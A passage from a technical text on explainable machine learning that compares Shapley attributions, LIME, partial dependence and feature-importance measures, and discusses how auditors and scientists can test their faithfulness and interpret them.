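Debugging is the clearest case for explanations that show what a model actually uses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that separates newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. But explanations of individual predictions showed that the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection, so the problem could not be detected from the accuracy figure. An explanation that listed religious words instead would have looked more sensible but hidden the fault.

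An auditor often has to check whether a model uses a forbidden input. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of decisions based on age, gender or race, which may be illegal under the American doctrine of disparate treatment. The auditor can check whether the forbidden feature is on the model's input list without any explanation method. Explanation methods become useful when the feature is on the list and the developer claims that it has little or no effect.

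### Interventional attributions

The shortcut for linear models from the lending example, weight times distance from the mean, is in symbols:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Before feature $i$ becomes known, its slot holds values drawn from the population, which average $\mu_i$. Afterwards it holds $x_i$. In a linear model, this replacement changes the expected output by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ whichever other features are already known, so the average over all orders is the same.

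Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted such a model to the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitting method sets small weights to zero, which left only three of the ten features with nonzero weights: 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the blood measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure. The data set scales every feature to have a mean of 0, so a patient with a scaled body mass index of 0.05, about one standard deviation above the mean, gets an attribution of $399 \times 0.05 \approx 20$ points for it. The other seven features get an attribution of zero for every patient.

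More complicated models need a program to estimate the values. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, does it as follows:

1. Choose a background set of real records.
2. Pick a subset $S$ of the features.
3. For each background record, build a spliced input that has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the background record's values for the rest. Run the model on it.
4. Average the outputs, which gives an estimate of $v(S)$.
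5. Repeat for many subsets, then use a weighted regression to find the feature scores that best reproduce all the estimates.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 40 background records and 1,500 subsets for a model with twelve features. One explanation therefore required 60,000 spliced inputs and took about two and a half seconds. The background set helps define the quantity being estimated, because it determines whom the program compares the applicant with. If it contains only approved applicants, the attributions explain why this applicant scored lower than they did, rather than why the score is below the average for everyone.

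### Why an unused feature should get zero

The most common argument for the interventional version is the Dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and Najmi state in terms of the model. A feature $i$ is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have:

$$f(x_i, x_{\text{rest}}) = f(x_i', x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x_i' \text{ and } x_{\text{rest}}$$

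The axiom requires every dummy feature to get an attribution of zero. Interventional attributions always satisfy it, because inserting the applicant's value for such a feature into a spliced input never changes the output.

Observational attributions can violate it, as the earlier examples showed. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with two features that have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. If the model gives the first feature no weight, its observational attribution is still

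$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\,x_1$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a weight of 1.8 and a value of −1, this gives the −0.72 assigned to savings in the lending example. An auditor who saw that number could wrongly conclude that the model responds to savings.

Shapley's original theory has a rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that giving credit to an unused feature doesn't break this rule, because the rule applies to the value function $v$ and not to $f$. An observational $v$ does change when someone learns an unused feature, because that feature carries information about the used ones.

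Observational attributions can also depend heavily on incidental details of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi considered a program that conditions on exact matches in the training records. If every value in a patient's record is unique, whichever feature comes first identifies that patient and gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data made all ten attributions identical. Analysts avoid this by matching approximately, but then they have to decide how close a match must be, and different choices gave different attributions.

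Chen and colleagues showed the violation on real health data in 2020. They used records of 25,535 people from NHANES, an American health survey, to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model had four inputs: age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They calculated attributions for these and for body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index received an interventional attribution of zero but a nonzero observational attribution, because it is correlated with the model's inputs. Including it in the observational calculation also reduced the credit given to the other features.

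Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument, which builds on their distinction between a person's true features and the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, a higher income may lead to higher savings. Inside the program, the number in the income slot has no influence on the number in the savings slot, and each affects only the output. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them to the applicant's values and leave the others distributed as they were. In Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, where "do" means setting a variable by force, the result is

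$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The only causal knowledge the argument uses is that a program's inputs determine its output.

Rozenfeld shows that, with two features, the observational attribution equals the average of two causal calculations, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. These assumptions can't both be true, and inside the program neither feature causes the other. Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use observational attributions when features are correlated. This is a good argument if the goal is to explain what the program does with its inputs. It is weaker if the goal is to learn what can be inferred about the output from a feature, because that question isn't about the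 effect of changing an input.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of attribution on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of attribution. They then reset up to ten features to their means, in order of rank, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each step. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, but this result was nearly certain in advance. In a linear model, the interventional attribution is exactly the change that comes from resetting a feature to its mean, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment illustrates the Dummy axiom well, since part of the observational credit went to features whose resetting has little or no effect, but it is not independent evidence for the interventional version.

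### Curves and local approximations

An attribution explains one prediction. To see how a feature affects predictions in general, analysts often draw a partial dependence plot. They set the feature to some value $v$ in every record, leave everything else as it is, run the model on all the altered records and average the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) defines it as

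$$PD_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(v, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

This is the interventional value function with only feature $j$ known, so a feature that the model doesn't use has a flat curve.

A flat partial dependence curve does not prove that a model ignores a feature. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, where both features have a mean of 0. Setting $x_1$ to any value $v$ gives an average output of $v \times 0 = 0$, so the curve is flat. The model still uses $x_1$, but its positive and negative effects cancel out in the average. If the features are independent, interventional attributions for the input (1, 1) are one half each, so here they do show that the model uses $x_1$. A flat curve alone is therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that a model does not use a forbidden feature.

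Partial dependence also uses unrealistic inputs. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) describes a model with height and weight as features, where the analyst sets everyone's height to 1.80 metres, including people who weigh 10 kilograms. Accumulated local effects, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends for correlated features, mostly avoid such inputs. For each height, the analyst takes only people who are already about that tall, changes their height slightly, and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction.

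Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, the method of local approximation mentioned earlier. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. Represent the message by which words are present.
2. Create thousands of variants by deleting random words, and run the classifier on each.
3. Give each variant $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original message $x$, so that similar variants count for more.
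4. Fit a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ words to the classifier's outputs, by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$.

The weights of $g$ are the explanation. The explanation is local, so a word that matters for this message may not matter for others. The width $\sigma$ determines how far from the message the approximation has to hold, and there is no general rule for choosing it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out two further limits. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear approximation will be faithful. The representation may also be unable to express what the model does. For example, a model that labels photographs as retro because they have a sepia tint can't be explained by listing patches of the image.

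LIME weights and Shapley values measure different things. For tabular data, a LIME weight is normally a slope, the change in the prediction per unit of change in the feature. A Shapley value is the feature's contribution to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. In a linear model, someone with exactly average income therefore has an interventional Shapley value of zero for income, however large the slope is. A developer needs the slope to estimate the effect of a small change in an input, and the contribution to explain why a prediction is unusual.

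### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should make important decisions with models that need no separate explanation, instead of explaining complicated models afterwards. One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, these three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system widely used in American courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

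Rudin objects to explaining a model afterwards mainly because the explanation can't be completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. An explanation can also agree with the model almost perfectly and still misdescribe how it computes its predictions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

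Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models are more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features in a table. Many people accept the loss of readability because they believe complicated models are more accurate. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more.

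There are several replies. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model is not readable if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to each prediction, even though anyone can inspect the weights. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) favours methods that work on any model, because such methods don't restrict what the model can express and allow comparisons between different types of model. Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, where it is also harder to say what a readable model would be. Also, an auditor usually has to examine the model a company already uses.

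Rudin's argument about fidelity is strongest against approximations such as LIME, which replace the model with something simpler. An exactly calculated interventional attribution summarises the model's behaviour rather than imitating the model. The summary leaves out a lot but need not contain anything false. Rudin proposes the term "summary statistics" for many so-called explanations. For a new model on tabular data, it makes sense to try a readable one first and to use a complicated one only if it is measurably better. Even a readable model's rules don't show everything an auditor may want to know. The three rules above don't mention race, but they may still pick out people of some races more often than others.

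### Impossible inputs and hidden proxies

The main objection to interventional attributions builds on Freiesleben and König's worry about unrealistic inputs. Some spliced inputs are impossible, such as Rozenfeld's example of an age under 16 combined with a driving licence.

Frye and colleagues used artificial data to show how such inputs can distort an attribution. Each of 10,000 records had 20 features. In normal records, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector identified every outlier. According to Frye and colleagues, the right explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Interventional attributions failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. Observational attributions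 failed much less often. Interventional attributions did worse because splicing two normal records with opposite hidden values produces an outlier, so the calculation compared the real outliers with many artificial ones.

These attributions do describe how the detector responds to spliced records. But someone who asks why the detector flagged a record wants a comparison with normal records, which spliced records represent poorly. The error is therefore in the choice of comparison, which is part of the estimand.

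The second part of the objection concerns proxies, features that carry information about a sensitive one. If a person's sex can be worked out from the other features, a developer can make the model use that reconstruction instead of the recorded sex. The new model gives the same output for every real person, but it no longer uses the sex input, so the interventional attribution for sex is zero. Frye and colleagues came close to this with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional attribution for sex fell to zero, while the observational attributions of the two networks were similar.

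How much this matters depends on which rule the auditor is enforcing. If the rule forbids using sex as an input, the zero is a correct answer and the second network complies. If the rule forbids systematically different scores for men and women, the zero is irrelevant, like the zero for savings in the lending example.

Observational attributions are not a reliable test of that second rule either. If a model uses only income, sex still gets a nonzero observational attribution wherever men and women earn different amounts, and this doesn't show whether using income is justified. Observational attributions can also miss differences between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a linear model that uses a feature $x_1$, where the protected feature is $x_1^2$. The interventional attribution of the protected feature is zero.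 If $x_1$ is symmetric around 0, the observational attribution is also zero, because a large $x_1^2$ makes very high and very low scores equally likely and leaves the average unchanged. Yet the spread of scores differs greatly between groups with different values of the protected feature. Comparing the groups' score distributions directly is safer and requires no attributions.

Rozenfeld accepts that impossible inputs are a problem but sees it as a practical one, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that analysts can at least partly fix. An auditor can reduce it by changing only the forbidden feature in real records and discarding any altered records that are implausible before counting how often the output changes.

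### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Some checks take only a few minutes:

| Check | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the Shapley values | The total differs from the prediction minus the average prediction | Interventional and observational values both pass |
| Give the model an extra input, copied from a real feature, and have the program discard it | The discarded input gets credit | Scores for the other features may still be inaccurate |
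| Repeat the calculation with new random samples | The scores or their order change noticeably | A stable result can be wrong every time |
| Remove the features with the highest scores | The prediction hardly changes | The result depends on what replaces the removed values |

Researchers usually turn the last check into a score. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, remove a record's $d$ features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measure the model's uncertainty $H$ after each removal:

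$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)}) - H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)}) - H(x^{(0)})}$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the record without its top $k$ features. A lower score is better. The score is close to 0 if the first few removals make the model as uncertain as it will get, and close to 1 if it doesn't become that uncertain until the last few.

Deletion tests share a weakness with attributions, because they also need values to replace the features they remove. The LendingClub experiment was a deletion test that used means as replacements, which guaranteed that the attribution measuring distance from the mean would score best. Deletion tests can also be uninformative. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports fidelity scores after removing between 3 and 82 features. For a neural network explained with LIME, the score fell from 0.984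 to 0.734. For boosted decision trees explained with SHAP, it was 0.620 at every step, so the test could not distinguish a good ranking of the remaining features from a bad one.

A different approach is to rebuild the predictions from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects up and measure how closely the total matches the model's output on new data. They prove that partial dependence curves give the best possible sum of this kind when features are independent. On 13 real data sets, where features are usually dependent, SHAP did best. They also deliberately damaged explanations to test whether common quality measures would detect the damage. Two measures that give higher scores to short or concentrated explanations scored the damaged versions above the originals.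 The rebuilding test works well for finding explanations that carry little information, but it can't rule out Rudin's COMPAS problem, in which an explanation predicts the outputs well using features that the model doesn't use.

Other tests compare attributions with a known answer, but that answer may describe the data rather than the model. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) generated data from simple rules with 20 features, most of them noise, and trained neural networks on the data. Where the rule involved interactions, SHAP assigned 50% of its attribution to noise features and LIME 63%. The known answer here is the rule that generated the data, not the rule the network learned. The network was right on all of its training examples but only 84% of new ones, and since the training labels contained random errors, it must have memorised some of those labels. It may well have used the noise features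 to do so, in which case a faithful explanation should give them credit.

Katakam also applied a popular test called ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. Five attribution methods got almost the same result on two real data sets. But because ROAR retrains the model, it tests how well a ranking describes the information in the data, like the economist's calculation in the lending example. Testing an explanation of a particular model requires either leaving that model unchanged or building a model by hand with a known rule.

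### How reliable attributions are in practice

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found that attributions can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the model's weights. Hwang and colleagues kept a classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into intervals before calculating SHAP values. For one person in a census data set, this lowered the score for age from 0.99 to 0.37, and age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In the most extreme cases, age moved 20 places. Merging two racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. A company could choose a grouping that makes a protected feature look harmless, so an auditor should decide how to represent the features before seeing any results.

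KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, so their results change a little even when someone repeats the same calculation. Patel's study from November 2026 adds a control for this noise, which earlier work lacked, by comparing it with the effect of grouping ages in six different ways, for 120 people and a model of income. SHAP's score for age changed by more than the noise in all six cases, while LIME's did so in only two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in their SHAP score for age with no change of class. The usual measure of how well LIME's local model fits stayed about the same throughout, so it would not have revealed the effect of the grouping.

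Part of this instability arises because the explanation is correct, but for changed data. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages before they enter a fixed model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a different age, against a background of people whose ages have also changed. With three equally wide groups, everyone under 41.3 is treated as 29.2 years old, so the explanation for a 40-year-old is really for a 29-year-old, although the chart still labels the feature "age". The order of the features hardly changed in Patel's data, which is more reassuring than the results of Hwang and colleagues. But the two studies used different models and data, so an auditor can't assume that the milder result will apply.

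Studies of robustness seem to contradict each other. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME the most robust of three methods and KernelSHAP the least, while Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated calculations. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both as highly unstable on a neural network. Much of the conflict probably arises because "robust" can refer to repeated runs on one input or to small changes in the input. In either sense, a robust method isn't necessarily faithful. A method that gave every prediction the same scores would be perfectly robust, and the benchmark that found LIME most robust also found that it had low faithfulness.

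Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because each method satisfies different axioms. A precise question can still rule methods out. If an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to a forbidden input, any method that gives credit to an unused feature is unsuitable, however well it scores on other measures. Among the remaining methods, the choice of background data still matters. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value and found that none was best on every measure, so auditors have to report which version they used and what they compared each person with.

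## Learning about the world from a trained model

A scientist who studies a trained model to learn about the world has to show that what holds for the model also holds outside it. This is easy for many traditional scientific models because each part stands for something in the world. In Newton's equations for two bodies, one symbol stands for the mass of one body and another for the distance between them. A neural network has thousands of parts with no such meaning, so the scientist needs another way to justify conclusions about the world.

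### What a model as a whole represents

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* illustrates the problem with a fictional researcher called Laura, who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She uses real records from Portuguese schools, which contain 32 attributes of each student and grades from 0 to 20. She starts with a straight line that predicts the maths grade from the Portuguese grade $x_p$:

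$$\hat m(x_p) = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x_p - 12.55)$$

The fitted line predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55. Each additional point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in maths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. These conclusions depend on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available features. The average squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, although some of this improvement may come from the extra features rather than the network. She can no longer interpret the fitted weights directly, because a large weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights. Some researchers still look for meaning in the internal parts of networks, but ordinary training doesn't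 require those parts to represent anything.

The network as a whole does represent something. Training searches for a function with a low average error. The function with the lowest possible error, which statisticians call the optimal predictor, depends only on the data-generating process and the error measure.

| Error that training minimises | What the optimal predictor returns |
|---|---|
| Squared error | The average outcome for people with these features |
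| Absolute error | The median outcome |
| Share of wrong classifications | The most likely class |
| Cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes | The probability of each class |

Laura's network minimises squared error, so the best possible version of it would return the average maths grade of all students with a given combination of features. That average is a fact about students, and an optimal model of any other type would return the same number. A real network only approximates the optimal predictor, but Laura can still use it to learn about students.

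### Five steps from a question to an answer

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* turns this idea into a procedure. Laura first has to formalise her question. She decides to ask what maths grade to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade:

$$Q(x_p) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x_p]$$

Here $Y$ is the maths grade. A different formalisation, such as the difference that Portuguese makes among students who are otherwise alike, would have led her to a different method.

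The second step is to show that the question is identifiable, which means that the optimal predictor $m$, together with some knowledge of how the features are distributed, is enough to answer it. The optimal predictor uses all the features, while the question mentions only one. Laura can bridge the gap by averaging over the other features, $X_{-p}$, as they occur among students with that Portuguese grade:

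$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[m(X) \mid X_p\bigr]$$

The third step applies the same calculation to the trained network $\hat m$ instead of $m$. The resulting curve is a conditional partial dependence plot. The calculation must be continuous, so that a network close to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the right one.

This curve differs from the ordinary partial dependence plot, which combines each value of a feature with everyone's values on the other features. In the lending example, the optimal predictor of repayment was $X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ is credit history, $X_2$ is savings and their correlation is 0.8. The ordinary curve for savings has a slope of 1. The conditional curve has a slope of 1.8, because people with more savings also tend to have better credit histories. This is the right answer to a question like Laura's. The same method applied to the lender's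 own model, $1.8\,x_1$, would give a slope of only $1.8 \times 0.8 = 1.44$, because that model isn't the optimal predictor.

In the fourth step, Laura estimates the curve from a limited number of students by averaging the network's predictions for everyone with the same Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of each record, with the Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. This treats students with neighbouring grades as similar, which she justifies because she knows that performance varies from day to day and that teachers mark inconsistently. The curve suggests that the maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only when the Portuguese grade is between 8 and 17.

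The last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which has two sources. Model error arises because the network isn't the optimal predictor, and estimation error because Laura averages over a finite number of students. To measure both, she repeats the analysis with networks trained on different samples of the data and with different evaluation samples, and calculates confidence intervals from the variation. Most of the uncertainty is model error. The intervals are narrow between grades 8 and 17 but wide outside that range, where there are few students, so the curve may only appear flat at the extremes. The intervals assume that the training method finds the optimal predictor on average, which nobody can test, and resampling the same records can understate the variation.

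Laura could have answered this question without a network, by averaging the actual maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. The paper advises against using a model when a more reliable calculation is available. It recommends the procedure when features are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to measure or lie in the future, because the model can then interpolate between the few known outcomes.

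### Association alone and association given the other features

Researchers often want a ranking of features instead of a curve. They then have to decide which other features, if any, to treat as already known when they judge a feature's importance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and knows which patients have a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, whether a biomarker is still worth measuring when all the others are available, or whether a few cheap measurements could replace an expensive one.

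*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states such questions compactly. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in the lowest achievable error when one may use the features in $S$ instead of predicting the same value for everyone, and let $P$ be the set of all features. Then

$$\text{alone: } v(\{j\}) \qquad\qquad \text{given the others: } v(P) - v(P \setminus \{j\})$$

How well a variable predicts an outcome alone does not determine how much it adds to the other variables, or vice versa. Suppose that two switches are each on or off at random, and a lamp is lit when exactly one of them is on. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, since it is lit half the time either way, but knowing both positions makes the prediction perfect. Now suppose that a second thermometer repeats the reading of the first with a little noise, and the outcome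 depends only on the first reading. The second reading is a good predictor alone but adds nothing once the first is known.

### The main measures of importance

Most measures of feature importance compare a model's error with and without the information in a feature, but they differ in how they remove that information. Let $L$ be the error on one record and $X_{-j}$ be all features except $X_j$.

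Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the records and leaves the model alone:

$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr]$$

The shuffled value $\tilde X_j$ is unrelated to the outcome and the other features. Conditional feature importance (CFI) uses the same formula but draws $\tilde X_j$ from values that are likely given the record's other features, so it mostly avoids impossible combinations. Like observational attributions, it needs a second model to estimate which values are likely.

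Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, removes the feature from the data and trains a new model $f_{-j}$:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr]$$

The economist's 0.36 in the lending example was a value of this kind. The opposite procedure trains a model on only one feature and compares the model's performance with that of a constant prediction, which measures how strongly that feature alone is associated with the outcome.

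SAGE applies the Shapley formula to predictive performance. Its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\bigr]$$

where $f_S$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output when none are. As with attributions, there are two ways to fill in the unknown features. Marginal SAGE ignores their correlation with the known ones, and conditional SAGE respects it.

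Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, present a package for the programming language R that calculates all of these measures, and try it on simulated data with a known process:

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_3 + \text{noise}$$

The second feature has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and the fourth is unrelated to everything else. If every feature has variance 1, we can calculate each measure exactly for the optimal predictor, $2x_1 + x_3$, using squared error.

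| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 4 | 2.56 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 1.44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional importance | 2.88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal SAGE | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For example, shuffling $X_1$ changes the prediction by $2(X_1 - \tilde X_1)$, whose average square is $4 \times 2 = 8$. Leaving $X_1$ out raises the error by only $4 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 1.44$, because $X_2$ can replace part of it. Conditional importance is exactly twice the leave-one-covariate-out value. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that this relationship always holds for squared error and the optimal predictor. The two measures therefore estimate the same quantity up to a factor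 of two, although many reviews put them in separate families because only one of them retrains the model.

Real models come close to these values without reaching them. Burk and colleagues trained a random forest on such data and obtained permutation importances of 6.67, 0.15, 1.82 and 0.00002. The second value should be zero, but the forest used $X_2$ as a partial substitute for $X_1$.

The meaning of a zero importance value also depends on the error measure. Ewald and colleagues describe a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes around their average. The optimal predictor under squared error ignores this feature, so its permutation importance is zero even though it is associated with the outcome. This does not happen with cross-entropy, because its optimal predictor returns the whole distribution of outcomes.

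### An irrelevant feature with an importance of 2

Permutation importance can also be large for a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. In a counterexample by Ewald and colleagues, $Y$ and $X_1$ are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The second feature is an exact copy, $X_2 = X_1$, and the model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

On real records the two terms cancel, so the model always predicts 0. That is the best possible prediction, and its average squared error is the variance of $Y$, which is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ destroys the match between the copies. The model now predicts $\tilde X_1 - X_2$, and the error becomes

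$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$$

The permutation importance of $X_1$ is therefore $3 - 1 = 2$. This value correctly describes the model, whose predictions change when the copies differ, but in the real world they always match.

Ordinary training can produce a model like this. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with five features, in which $X_2$ was a nearly exact copy of $X_1$ and neither was related to the outcome. They fitted a linear model with interactions to 70% of the records. It explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, with a mean squared error of about 0.01. The model included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which has almost no effect on predictions as long as the two features match. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the match and adds about $0.36^2 \times 2 = 0.26$ to the error through this term alone, so permutation importance rated both features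 as relevant. Conditional importance and leave-one-covariate-out did not. High accuracy on the test data doesn't rule out this problem, because the two features match there too.

### Why two methods rank bike rentals differently

A well-known data set records the number of bikes rented on each of 731 days, with 12 features such as temperature, season, month, wind speed and day of the week. Ewald and colleagues imagine a data scientist who trains a random forest on it and wants to know what drives rentals. The forest explains 90% of the variance in test data. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out both put temperature and season among the top six features, but they rank the features differently.

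The two scores can both be right even though they disagree, because they estimate different quantities. Shuffling temperature gives some January days a July temperature. The forest relies on temperature, so its predictions for those days become much worse. When the data scientist instead removes temperature and trains a new forest, the season and the month supply much of the same information, so the error rises less.

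Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features at the top of the leave-one-covariate-out ranking, which include the weather, the month and the wind speed, carry information about rentals that the other features lack. They are more cautious about the top features by permutation importance. These may share their information with other features, or may have no association with rentals and affect the forest's predictions only in the way that the copies did. A data scientist who wants to know about temperature alone can plot rentals against temperature. Ewald and colleagues point out that a direct statistical test is simpler than most of these methods for studying associations of single features.

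### What marginal SAGE measures

Researchers disagree about which of the two questions some of these methods answer. Ewald and colleagues linked permutation importance and marginal SAGE to whether a feature on its own is associated with the target, assuming that features are independent or nearly so. This seems natural, since both methods ignore the correlations between features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue instead that both methods detect whether a feature adds information given all the others.

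The argument is that the optimal predictor does not use a feature that adds no information to the others. Changing the feature then never changes the prediction, whichever replacement values one uses, so permutation importance and marginal SAGE are both zero. Training has in effect already filtered out the redundant features. In the table above, the second feature, $X_2$, is strongly associated with the outcome on its own (2.56), yet both methods give it zero. In the lamp example, each switch has high permutation importance but no association with the outcome on its own. The names "marginal" and "conditional" are misleading, because marginal SAGE is zero for features that are redundant given the others, while conditional SAGE gives $X_2$ a value of 1.28.

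Reyero Lobo and colleagues go further and propose that any measure of importance should, at a minimum, be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing beyond the other features. Conditional SAGE fails this requirement, so they consider it unsuitable for scientific discovery. They tested the requirement on the bike data with the feature "year", which they regard as irrelevant. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out gave it an importance of about zero, but conditional SAGE did not.

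They are right about the optimal predictor, but their proof assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the counterexample with identical copies. The simulation with nearly identical copies satisfies this assumption, yet a fitted model with excellent accuracy still gave the wrong result. Permutation importance is therefore a risky way to learn about the world when some features are almost interchangeable.

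The requirement is also less neutral than the word "minimal" suggests. If the bike data include a count of days since the start, as they did for Ewald and colleagues, the year adds nothing because the count determines it. Someone who asks whether people rented more bikes in the second year still deserves a positive answer. Likewise, a doctor looking for one cheap test wants to know about $X_2$ in the table. *Null importance* (2026) puts this better by separating several senses in which a feature can have zero importance: the function doesn't use it, it has no statistical association with the outcome, it doesn't reduce the error, or it has no causal effect. A feature can be unimportant in one sense and important in another, so the researcher has to choose the sense before choosing the method.

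### Searching for genes

A search for disease genes shows how the choice of model and the choice of method can substitute for each other. Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Biologists want to know which genes determine how the cancer responds to a drug, but nobody has the true list to check a ranking against. So the team kept the real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated the drug response as the sum of the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise.

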